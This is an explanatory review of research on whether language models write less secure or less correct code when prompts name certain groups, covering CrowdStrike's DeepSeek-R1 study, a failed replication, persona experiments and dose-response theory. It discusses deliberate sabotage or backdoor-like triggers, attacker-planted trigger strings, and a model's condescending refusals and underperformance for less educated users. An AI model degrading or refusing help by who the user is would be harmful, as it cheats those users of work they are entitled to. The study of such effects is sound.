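# Training experiments that tie group names to low-quality examples

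## What the experiments are meant to settle

Large language models are programs that learn from existing text to write new text, including computer code. Since 2025, several companies that test these models have reported that some write less secure code when a request mentions a particular group, place or employer, even when the mention is irrelevant to the programming task. One proposed cause is that the names appeared next to worse code in the models' training text. A researcher could test this by training a small model on text in which chosen names accompany buggy code at a known rate, then measuring how much worse the model's code gets when a prompt contains one of those names.

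*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, describes an example from DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's researchers asked the model for code to handle financial transactions, and it wrote a secure, ready-to-use program. They then added the words "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The new program had secret values written directly into the code, read users' data by an insecure method, and was not valid code in the language it was supposed to be in.

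One pair of answers proves little, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. This pair also differs in two respects, the bank and Tibet, so a fairer comparison is with "for a financial institution" alone, which is also in CrowdStrike's list of additions. But CrowdStrike reported that several such names raised the rate of vulnerable code across 50 coding tasks, with five attempts at each prompt. A group token is a word or phrase that names a group, place or affiliation. The quality gap is the difference in the rate of bad outputs with and without the group token on the same task.

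The gap itself is open to doubt. A researcher who posts on LessWrong as gersonkroiz tried and failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's result, but cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. If the gap is real, what could produce it?

### Three explanations

The Washington Post reported CrowdStrike's finding in September 2025, along with three possible explanations from Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the firm, and other experts. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the passage.

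The most sinister explanation is that the model withholds or sabotages help because the Chinese government directed it to. A model can't obey a government unless it has been trained to, so in practice this would mean that somebody at the developer deliberately built the behaviour in.

Uneven training data would need no such intention. Coding projects from regions like Tibet or Xinjiang may be of lower quality, or come from less experienced developers, while projects connected with the United States may be cleaner. A model that imitates what it has read would then imitate the difference. (The Post's version also allows for somebody having tampered with the Tibetan code on purpose, which makes this explanation a good deal less innocent.)

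The remaining possibility, inferred badness, is that a model told that a region is rebellious infers that it should produce flawed code, without being instructed to and without having seen worse code from there. CrowdStrike later suggested something similar, that training for political conformity may have taught DeepSeek-R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and that these associations made its code worse. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

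CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code, but acknowledges that it lacks the information to assess the cause. More than one explanation could be true, since a model's training data could have included both worse code from Tibet and a lot of hostile writing about it.

### Why prompts cannot separate them

Someone who has only the finished model can measure how often it writes bad code with and without the name. All three explanations predict a higher rate with the name.

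Testing more names is of limited help because the same result can fit several explanations. A gap for Tibet and Falun Gong, the religious movement banned in China, fits a directive against groups that Beijing disfavours. It also fits inferred badness, since much Chinese text about those groups is presumably hostile, and uneven data, if the people who write code for such groups are few and inexperienced. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* points out that uneven data would explain why DeepSeek's most secure code was for the United States. But a company looking for customers abroad might also want its best work to go there, a motive that the Post's text mentions.

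DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the passages CrowdStrike found there don't establish why some of its code is flawed. They describe Falun Gong as a sensitive group and mention that helping it might be against policies. However, they come from requests the model then refused, not from requests it answered with flawed code. The model could also have learned to write such passages either from a developer's training examples or from ordinary writing about Chinese censorship.

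Removing a gap also does not reveal where it came from. In October 2026 the firm Hirundo reported that Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote vulnerable applications more often for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), the difference disappeared after an adjustment to the model. Such an adjustment could suppress a gap of any origin. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which tested five models for similar effects, also acknowledges that its evidence does not show deliberate insertion.

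Developers rarely publish their training data, and counting examples in it would not be enough to show what caused a model's behavior. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* that a match between how often words occur together in a corpus and what a model predicts is only a correlation. If the files that mention Tibet are buggier than others, the same corpus may well contain more hostile articles about Tibet, and counting buggy files would not show which of the two affected the model. The classic remedy, they write, is to retrain the model on data with altered co-occurrence and measure the effect.

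### How a co-occurrence becomes a probability

Developers build a model in stages, the largest of which is pretraining. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that does come next somewhat more probable. This is called next-token prediction. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, typically requests paired with the answers the developer wants. Many developers then add a stage in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

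Nothing in next-token prediction marks code as good or bad. A file might open with the comment "billing module, Lhasa office" and later have to look up a customer in a database. The programmer can keep the customer's input separate from the database command, which is safe, or paste the input straight into the command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. Where the two versions diverge, the model has to divide its probability between them.

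Suppose that in training files with such a comment the unsafe version follows in a fraction q of cases, and that the model gives it probability p. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really came next. Averaged over those files, the penalty is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero exactly when p = q. So training pushes the model towards writing the unsafe version as often as it occurred after such comments. This turns a co-occurrence in text into a conditional probability, P(bad | name), which is the probability of bad code given that the name is present. A model that reproduces the training rate in this way shows calibrated imitation.

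Real models fall short of this ideal. A model learns to predict text from everything that precedes it, and the name is only a small part of that. If the Lhasa files are buggier only because beginners wrote them, and beginners' code has other recognisable features, the model may associate the bugs with those features and hardly at all with the name. A comment at the top of a file also differs from an instruction in a system prompt, so an association learned from one may not carry over to the other. Fine-tuning on good answers can weaken the association further.

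Still, a model can rely on co-occurrence more than it should. Elazar and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. Chicago is the place that occurs most often with his name in their training text, so a model that ignores the word "born" will answer Chicago. Using statistical estimates instead of retraining, they found that similar shortcuts influenced the predictions of the 32 models they examined.

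### Measuring the correlation

"Worse code occurred near the name" can mean very different things depending on the numbers. Suppose a training set has 100,000 code files that do not mention a certain group, and 20,000 of them are buggy. Another 1,000 files, otherwise comparable, mention the group once each. The group's name also appears 9,000 times in news articles, encyclopedias and other text that contains no code. The table shows what happens as the experimenter makes more of the 1,000 files buggy. All the counts are invented.

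| Buggy files among the 1,000 | Dose | Base rate | Odds ratio | Marker purity | Quality gap under calibrated imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2% | 0 points |
| 250 | 25% | 20% | 1.33 | 2.5% | 5 points |
| 500 | 50% | 20% | 4 | 5% | 30 points |
| 900 | 90% | 20% | 36 | 9% | 70 points |

A bad example is a training document that contains buggy or insecure code, or a wrong answer, as judged by a stated test. The dose is the share of documents containing the group token that are bad examples. The base rate is the same share among comparable documents without the token. A dose creates an association only if it differs from the base rate. For example, a 25% dose of buggy code creates no association if 25% of comparable code without the token is also buggy.

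The odds ratio compares the odds of a bug in files with the name to the odds in files without it. With the name, 250 files are buggy and 750 are sound, so the odds are 250/750, or 0.333. Without the name, they are 20,000/80,000, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.33, where 1 would mean no association. The ratio is useful because the same difference in percentage points can be a weak signal or a strong one. An increase from 20% to 25% gives an odds ratio of 1.33, while an increase from 1% to 6% gives about 6.3.

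The number of documents also matters. If 40 files contain the name, a 25% dose means ten are buggy, compared with eight at the base rate. Two extra files give a model little to learn from, even though the dose and the odds ratio are the same as before.

Marker purity is the share of a word's training occurrences that fall in bad examples, and it is easy to confuse with the dose. In the last row, 90% of the code files containing the name are buggy, but purity is only 9% because most mentions of the group are in newspapers and similar sources. A nonsense string that an attacker plants in 250 buggy files and nowhere else has a purity of 100%. Much of the experimental work on linking words to bad outputs uses such strings, which differ greatly from ordinary group names because those appear mostly outside bad examples.

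The dose-response curve plots the quality gap against the dose. The last column of the table shows one possible curve, a straight line that starts from a gap of zero at the base rate. A real model's curve might stay flat until the dose is high, or rise faster than the line.

### What setting the dose can show

An experimenter who controls the training text can separate the explanations because each requires different training data. The uneven-data explanation requires extra bugs in the files that contain the group's name. Inferred badness requires hostile text about the group but not extra bugs, and a directive requires training that specifically rewards bad work for the group. If the experimenter invents the names, assigns them to files at random and changes only the number of extra bugs, the names have no reputation and there is no directive to follow. A gap in code quality between names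 that grows with the number of extra bugs must then come from the uneven data.

The experiments follow the logic of a controlled trial. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines the causal effect of a property of the data as the measurable change in a model's behaviour after a controlled edit to that property. Under this definition, the property need not be the only cause of the behaviour, and the edit need not eliminate it.

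The experiments need a control name whose examples are low-quality at exactly the base rate. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that changing a single character in a prompt can flip a model's code from secure to vulnerable, so any added phrase might do some damage, whatever it names. The experiments therefore have to compare names tied to low-quality examples at different rates, across enough tasks and training runs to average out the effects of wording and chance.

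Even a clean result would show only that uneven data can produce a gap of a certain size, at a certain dose, in a model of a certain size. To conclude that uneven data did produce the gap in DeepSeek-R1, researchers would also need to know how much worse the code near those names was in DeepSeek's training set. A null result at realistic doses would count against the uneven-data explanation, although a larger model might learn an association too faint for a small one to pick up.

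Nobody appears to have published the direct experiment, with group names, buggy code and a range of doses, but existing experiments each cover part of it. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) tests the effect of low-quality code, without group names. It compares a code model fine-tuned on a full dataset with one fine-tuned on the roughly 4.2 million examples left after removing low-quality and syntactically incorrect functions, and tests both on 551,641 functions. Nadkarni and colleagues study associations in text other than code. In one case study, they swap the gender of pronouns in real pretraining documents that mention certain professions, retrain, and look for a change in the model's gender bias. Other researchers have trained small models on invented sources of differing reliability, or planted trigger strings whose purity is close to 100%. Applying any of these results to an ordinary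 name at a dose of 25% requires an account of how the gap should change as the correlation weakens.

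## Quality gaps measured in finished models

### The DeepSeek-R1 figures

CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 is still the main evidence that naming a group can make a model's code less secure. Every system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", followed by up to two phrases. One described a setting, such as "for a healthcare provider", and the other was geopolitical, such as "run by Uyghurs". CrowdStrike lists 11 general settings, 13 named organisations and eight geopolitical phrases, and counts 121 wordings in total. The total matches combining each general setting, or none, with each geopolitical phrase, or none (12 × 9 = 108), and using the 13 organisations on their own. The model attempted 50 coding tasks five times each, giving 250 responses per wording.

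A second language model then scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were vulnerable, meaning that they had flaws an attacker could exploit. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase from 19% to 27.2% is 43%.

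As with the Tibetan bank, it is fairer to compare with the setting alone, but CrowdStrike's November report omits the rate for control systems with no place or group named. The Washington Post had published a figure for this two months earlier, in the passage that Slashdot quotes, and Tom's Hardware repeats it in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

| What the code was for | Vulnerable or flawed responses | Published |
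|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 19% | November 2025 |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | September 2025 |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | November 2025 |
| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | September 2025 |

Measured against 22.8%, the gap due to "Tibet" is 4.4 points, about half the headline figure. This fits the Post's description of requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong as "somewhat more apt" to get low-quality code.

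The two reports may not use the same measure, however. The Post counted answers "containing flaws", while CrowdStrike's 27.2% refers to severe vulnerabilities. If the September count included milder flaws, the comparable rate for control systems would be below 22.8% and the gap for Tibet would be larger than 4.4 points. The figures do at least look like shares of the same number of responses: 22.8% and 27.2% are exactly 57 and 68 out of 250. (One percentage in four would pass that check by luck.)

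It is also unclear whether the words "industrial control system" make any difference. The Post described such requests as the riskiest type, but chance alone could explain that ranking. If the true rate were 19% in all 12 settings and the responses were independent, the highest of the 12 results would still be about 23% on average. *SecDrift* (2026), a study of whether naming an industry changes the security of a model's code, found no significant effect in either direction. If the same is true here, 19% is as fair a comparison as 22.8%. But DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts in that study, so the result is weak evidence about this model.

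### How much of the gap could be chance

A gap of 4.4 points in 250 responses is 11 extra vulnerable programs. The usual yardstick is the standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. For two independent sets of n responses with rates p₁ and p₂, it is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.272 × 0.728 + 0.228 × 0.772) / 250] ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 points. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, and this one is 1.1. The 95% range runs from about −3 to +12 points, so the data are compatible with Tibet having no effect and also with an effect larger than CrowdStrike's headline.

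The 8.2-point difference is stronger evidence. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, the standard error is about 3.8 points, so the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. But CrowdStrike tested 120 wordings against the plain prompt, and if none had any effect, about six would still differ from it by more than two standard errors by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several wordings produced statistically significant differences, but doesn't name its test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Uren suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives a rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet outside control systems.

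The standard error of 3.9 points is probably too large, because every wording was tested on the same 50 tasks and the responses are therefore not independent. The model probably fails some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and comparing each task with itself cancels out these differences. If half the variation in outcomes comes from differences in task difficulty, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and the 4.4-point gap is 1.6 standard errors. If four-fifths comes from task difficulty, the standard error is 1.7 points and the gap becomes fairly convincing.

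Those figures apply only to the 50 tasks that CrowdStrike chose. To say anything about coding tasks in general, a researcher would need to subtract one rate from the other within each task and see how much the 50 differences vary. Eleven extra vulnerable programs could come from slightly worse code across all the tasks, or from three tasks on which the word "Tibet" happened to change the model's approach. CrowdStrike has not published results by task.

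CrowdStrike probably has the data for a much stronger test. If the count of wordings above is right, 12 of them mention Tibet, and each has a matching version without it. Pooling them would compare 3,000 responses with 3,000 others, with a standard error of about one point. CrowdStrike may have done this when it concluded that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong lead to significantly less secure code. The study doesn't report the size of the pooled gap, which would be its most useful number.

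### The judge and the refusals

To check the judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen responses by hand. The judge was right on 77 of them, an accuracy of 91%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its vulnerability reports that were correct with the share of vulnerable programs it found, was 0.89.

If the F1 score refers to the vulnerable class, as it usually does, eight errors and a score of 0.89 imply that the judge correctly flagged between 31 and 34 programs. In that case, the employee considered at least 36% of the 85 programs vulnerable, far more than 19% or even 27.2%. The sample may have included responses from weaker models, or "vulnerable" may have covered more in this check than in the headline figures. The second doubt also applies to the comparison between September and November.

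Random judging errors make the measured gap smaller than the true one. A judge that correctly labels 90% of vulnerable programs and 90% of secure ones would turn a true gap of 5.5 points into a measured 4.4. It would be a more serious problem if the group names affected the judge's labels. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge was shown the system prompt, and the code itself can mention the group in comments or page titles. A judge with its own associations about Tibet might then be more likely to label the same code vulnerable. A check of 85 responses, fewer than one per wording, is too small to detect this.

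DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong, so their rates of bad code cover only the requests it accepted. If it was more likely to accept tasks on which it tends to write vulnerable code, the gap would grow even if no program got worse. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap for the Islamic State. Even if only about 98 of the 250 responses contained code, 42.1% is more than three standard errors above 22.8%.

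The uneven-data explanation doesn't easily account for that largest gap, since presumably very little public code is labeled as being for the Islamic State. The gap is easier to explain by inferred badness, because hostile text about the group is plentiful in every language, or by a refusal that training only partly instilled. This doesn't settle the explanation for Tibet, where the gap is much smaller and DeepSeek-R1 didn't refuse.

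CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model, from the American company Meta, on DeepSeek-R1's responses. It found that the biases largely carried over and were often more extreme. The smaller model did not learn from DeepSeek's original training text, so if its gap came from DeepSeek-R1, it came through the responses. That would show that a model can pick up such a gap from examples, though not how DeepSeek-R1 acquired it. CrowdStrike gives no figures for the smaller model and does not compare it with the Llama model before DeepSeek retrained it.

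### The failed replication

Gerson Kroiz, the LessWrong author mentioned earlier, and Aditya Singh describe their attempt to reproduce these results in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They added much more than a place name to the prompt. In one version, they told the model that it worked for "AquaFlow Control Systems", a company that supplied water-treatment plants and promoted Falun Gong's ideology. In another, they added that the company was affiliated with a Falun Gong terrorist group. They still could not reproduce the effect.

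In one of Kroiz and Singh's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 85% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's. Both judges scored code from 1 to 5. Kroiz and Singh counted a score of 3 or more as vulnerable, but CrowdStrike has not said what threshold it used. A reader of the post suggested that the tasks were too hard for the model or that the judge was flagging safe code as vulnerable, and Kroiz agreed that both were possible. He and Singh have no background in security, and he had tried several versions of the tasks and of the judge's instructions without success.

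One commenter read the model's answers and agreed with the judge that the code was extremely insecure. He proposed a separate marking scheme for each task, in which the judge would look only for that task's most likely flaw. Kroiz replied that they had already tried yes-or-no schemes of this kind. After looking further, the commenter decided that their method was fine and that the problem was with DeepSeek.

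If he is right, the replication has a different weakness, because a rate of 85% leaves little room for a name to raise it. If a name multiplies the odds of vulnerable code by the same factor in both studies, CrowdStrike's 8.2-point gap would shrink to about 5 points at a baseline of 85%, and the 4.4-point gap for Tibet would shrink to less than 3. The failure to replicate is therefore evidence against a large, robust effect that any competent tester would find, but only weak evidence against a small one. It also doesn't show what caused the gap, if there is one.

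### Developers with a stated background

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, used far more tasks: 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style puzzles with hidden tests. They ran each program and counted it as correct only if it passed every test. Each persona prompt told the model that it was helping a developer with a certain background. The 18 personas combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian, Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. Each model wrote one program per problem for each persona, and one for a neutral prompt.

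Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.58% of the problems with the neutral prompt and fewer with every persona. The declines ranged from 0.19 to 3.60 percentage points, with a reported average of 1.54. After the researchers corrected for testing 18 personas, only the decline for a junior, non-binary Indian developer was statistically significant. The model solved 78 problems with the neutral prompt but not with this persona, and 40 with this persona but not with the neutral prompt, a net loss of 38 problems, or 3.60 points.

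Gupta and colleagues paired the answers by task and looked only at the 118 problems where the outcomes differed. This gives a standard error of 1.0 point, compared with 2.1 points if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated. CrowdStrike's published figures don't allow this pairing.

Gemini scored lower with all 18 personas than in the neutral condition, but all 18 comparisons share a single neutral run. If Gemini happened to do well on that run, every persona would look bad. With the senior Spanish man persona, it solved only two fewer problems than in the neutral run, yet the published statistics imply that the outcomes differed on 112 problems, with 57 solved only in the neutral run and 55 only with the persona. If those differences are all noise, the neutral score alone has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the average decline is roughly twice that. The effect may well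 be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than 18 declines out of 18 suggests.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, scored higher with every persona. It solved 36.68% of the problems with the neutral prompt and between 3.4 and 5.7 points more with each persona, and all 18 gains were significant. However, the model often reached its output limit while still reasoning and so produced no usable program. This happened on 275 problems with the neutral prompt and about 203 with each persona. These cut-off answers count as failures in the accuracy figures, which are shares of all 1,055 problems. Among completed answers, the model got 49.6% right with the neutral prompt and about 51% with a persona, a gain of less than 2 points, compared with an average of 4.5 across all problems. This comparison is also imperfect, because three-quarters of the cut-off answers were to hard problems. But much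 of the apparent improvement probably comes from the model finishing more often, for whatever reason, rather than from writing better code for Brazilians.

Security issues showed no pattern across personas. An automated scanner flagged 40 minor issues in about 20,000 Gemini programs. For GPT-OSS-120B it flagged 916 in about 16,000 programs, with 48 under the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 per persona. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because competition puzzles rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages, and none of the personas is politically sensitive to the Chinese government.

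Experience is the most interesting of the three traits for explaining Gemini's declines, because text by self-described beginners very likely does contain more mistakes. The declines average 2.2 points for the nine junior personas and 1.1 for the nine senior ones, which is the direction we would expect if beginners' code in the training data were worse. Gemini's code for juniors also scored worse on a standard maintainability index. But Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have been writing longer, more instructive code for people who seemed to need it, which could lower both scores even if the model wasn't imitating bad code. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant difference in maintainability for any persona. If public code did link these groups to lower quality, two models trained on a lot of it might be expected to show differences in the same direction.

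### Users described as less educated

The idea that a model might give worse answers to some people predates the DeepSeek story. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. They placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. The test used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

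On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than they did when given no user biography. The declines were smaller on the science questions, and not significant for GPT-4. Country mattered little for highly educated users of GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets of questions.

Part of this gap came from refusals, which the researchers counted as incorrect. Claude declined to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. Some of the refusals were openly condescending. In one, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed to be outside the experience of someone from a small village. Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it can't have lacked the knowledge.

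Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is bias in the training data. The other is the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm their misconceptions, which would train the model to tell uninformed users what they already believe. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes. Language models wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these exaggerate stereotypes. A biography in broken English also resembles text in which mistakes are common, so a model could make mistakes because of the style, without associating anything with the user's group. An experiment on group tokens has to keep such clues out of the rest of the prompt.

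### What a model represents about its user

A biography or a name might work through an intermediate step, in which the model represents the user as less competent and adjusts its help to match. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for that step inside three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its internal state. The researchers recorded these states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and for sentences by novices. They subtracted the novice average from the expert average to get a direction, e. The expertise score of a new prompt is how far its final internal state, h, points that way:

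E = h · e / ‖e‖.

Adding the direction e to the model's internal state while it was writing raised the reading level of its answers to professional questions, and subtracting e lowered it. In a hiring task with 111 résumés, Gemma-2-2B recommended 49.6% of candidates with its internal state unchanged, 74.6% with e added and 24.8% with e subtracted.

The final experiment added phrases such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to the questions. Expertise scores varied with race, gender and income, while the reading level of the answers varied with income but barely with race or gender. In the hiring task, scores also differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. A test of a model's answers could therefore miss an association the model makes with a group.

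The differences don't follow a simple stereotype, since Gemma-2-9B had high expertise scores for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Their size is also somewhat uncertain, because Fuentes and Mueller write in the caption to their main chart that they observed no significant differences by gender or race. For Llama-3-8B, the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the score may not measure the same thing in every model.

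The work is limited as evidence about DeepSeek. The researchers did not test code, and reading level does not measure quality, because a plainer answer can be just as correct. They also examined only finished models, so they could not tell whether a lower expertise score comes from text that portrays a group as unskilled or from bad code that appeared near the group's name.

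## What theory predicts as the correlation grows

An experimenter who trains models at several doses needs to know what gap to expect at each one. Calibrated imitation gives the simplest prediction, the straight line described earlier. The gap is the dose, d, minus the base rate, b:

quality gap = P(bad | name) − P(bad | no name) = d − b.

Once the model has learned the rates, the predicted gap in code no longer depends on the number of documents or on marker purity. A name that also occurs 9,000 times in newspapers should produce the same gap as one that occurs only in code.

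The earlier derivation covered a single point in a file, where the next line was either safe or unsafe. But security is a property of whole programs, and a safe program can be written in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect rate-matching for whole programs too. The researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. In a calibrated model, if 70% of the samples agree, the shared answer is right 70% of the time. Models with no training beyond pretraining were close to calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

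Nakkiran and colleagues argue that an overconfident model could lower its training penalty with a simple correction, which pretraining should already have found. The argument works for any way of sorting answers into classes, so it could cover secure and vulnerable programs. But it requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to fall in each class. This is easier for a question about the capital of France than for a program that might have a security hole on line 60. They tested question answering, not code.

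A model can also be calibrated on average without using the name. At a 25% dose, the invented dataset from earlier has 20,250 buggy files out of 101,000. A model that gave every file a 20.05% risk would be well calibrated across the whole set and would show no gap.

### Other clues in the prompt

A real prompt contains more than a name. It may include carefully tested code, or ask explicitly for protection against attackers. Suppose that these other clues put the risk of bad code at r when the name is absent. By Bayes' rule, adding the name multiplies the odds:

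odds(bad | name, clues) = odds(bad | no name, clues) × OR,

where OR is the odds ratio from the training data. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log[p / (1 − p)] = log[r / (1 − r)] + log OR.

The name always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on r. With a base rate of 20% and a dose of 25%, the odds ratio is 1.33. If the surrounding code has already lowered the risk to 2%, the odds are 0.0204. Multiplying by 1.33 gives 0.0272, a risk of 2.65%, so the name adds 0.65 points instead of 5.

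| Risk without the name | With the name, OR 1.33 | With the name, OR 4 | With the name, OR 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.1% | 80% | 97.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | 2.65% | 7.5% | 42.4% |

Small gaps take many answers to detect. For the gap to equal two standard errors, a tester needs about 560 independent answers per condition when the risk rises from 20% to 25%, and about 4,300 when it rises from 2% to 2.65%. An odds ratio of 1.33 can produce a gap of at most 7.2 percentage points, whatever the starting risk. The narrower of the two possible gaps for Tibet in CrowdStrike's figures, from 22.8% to 27.2%, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.27.

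All this assumes that the name and the other clues are independent given quality. That is, among bad files, and separately among good ones, the name is equally common whatever the other clues are. This assumption fails in the earlier case, where files with the name are buggier only because beginners write more of them. Suppose that 40% of beginners' files and 10% of experts' files are buggy, and that beginners write a third of the ordinary files but half of those with the name. Then 20% of ordinary files and 25% of files with the name are buggy, as before. But if the rest of the prompt already shows that a beginner wrote the code, the risk is 40% with or without the name. The formula would wrongly predict that the name raises it to 47%.

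The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If all the extra bugs are in the fifth of the group's files that deal with databases, a 5-point difference overall is a 25-point difference on database tasks and no difference on the rest. A tester who averages over a mixed set of tasks would see a small gap and miss that it comes from the database tasks.

Real models don't combine clues this neatly. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to write news headlines, with a label in front of each article asking for a long or a short one. In training the label always matched the headline, so by Bayes' rule it should have outweighed every other clue. The model produced a headline of the requested length 89.6% of the time when the article's real headline was also that length, but 64.1% of the time when it wasn't, because the model had also learned which kinds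 of article tend to get long headlines. An ordinary name is a far weaker clue than that label, so the rest of the prompt could easily mask its effect.

### What could bend the line

The simplest reason for a curve to fall below d − b is that the model has seen too few documents. In the earlier case of 40 files, the 20% base rate has a 27% chance of producing ten or more buggy files, and ten is the number expected at a 25% dose, so a cautious learner will mostly ignore the name. A 5-point excess reaches two standard errors only at about 256 files.

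A less cautious learner would pick up accidental correlations. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* that many words will correlate with a label by chance when the vocabulary is very large and the data are finite. They think this helps explain why replacing about 10% of the words in a review with near-synonyms cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%. A name that the experimenter never tied to bad code might therefore show a gap too, which is a reason to use many names and shuffle their doses between training runs.

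Rarity can also cause mistakes without any bad examples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that even error-free training text produces a model that makes errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, trained a small model on text generated from known word frequencies. It gave some probability to words that never followed in that context, especially where many different words could come next. Rarity matters most for questions about a group, since looking up a customer in a database takes the same knowledge no matter whose database it is. Still, a control name should occur in as many documents as the name under test, or a difference between them could reflect rarity instead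 of bad examples.

A model's limited capacity could produce a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text and trained models with 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers). When biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the text, the models recalled almost none of the facts. Recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. Training for much longer at 20%, until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, barely helped. The researchers argue that a small model's capacity goes to whatever reduces the training penalty most, and that below a certain share, learning the biographies reduces it less than learning the other text does.

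What is it worth to a model to learn about the name? If the model treats named files like all the others, it loses on average

d log(d/b) + (1 − d) log[(1 − d)/(1 − b)]

per named file, measured at the fork between good and bad code. With a base rate of 20%, this is 0.0074 at a dose of 25% and 0.223 at a dose of 50%. The gap is six times larger at the higher dose, but the reward for learning it is 30 times larger. A small model might therefore ignore the name at low doses and learn it at high ones, and the curve would be flat at first and then rise. The comparison with the biographies is loose, however. Gu and colleagues varied the share of all training text, not the dose, and one bug rate should take far less capacity to store than facts about 320,000 people. They also warn that small models may say little about how larger ones will perform on the same data.

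The curve bends differently if the model sorts sources into types. Suppose it recognises only reliable sources, with bugs in 10% of files, and unreliable ones, with bugs in 60%. If a fifth of sources are unreliable, the average is 20%, as before. After 40 files with a dose of 30%, the model infers that the source is probably reliable, and the predicted bug rate for the name is about 13%. At a dose of 35%, it infers that the source is probably unreliable, and the prediction jumps to 57%. Higher doses barely change the prediction, so the curve has a steep step followed by a plateau. Just below the step, the group gets better code than average despite having worse code in the data. Real models can use more than two categories, but experiments with invented sources, covered in the next section, suggest that they do sort sources by reliability.

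### From probabilities to written code

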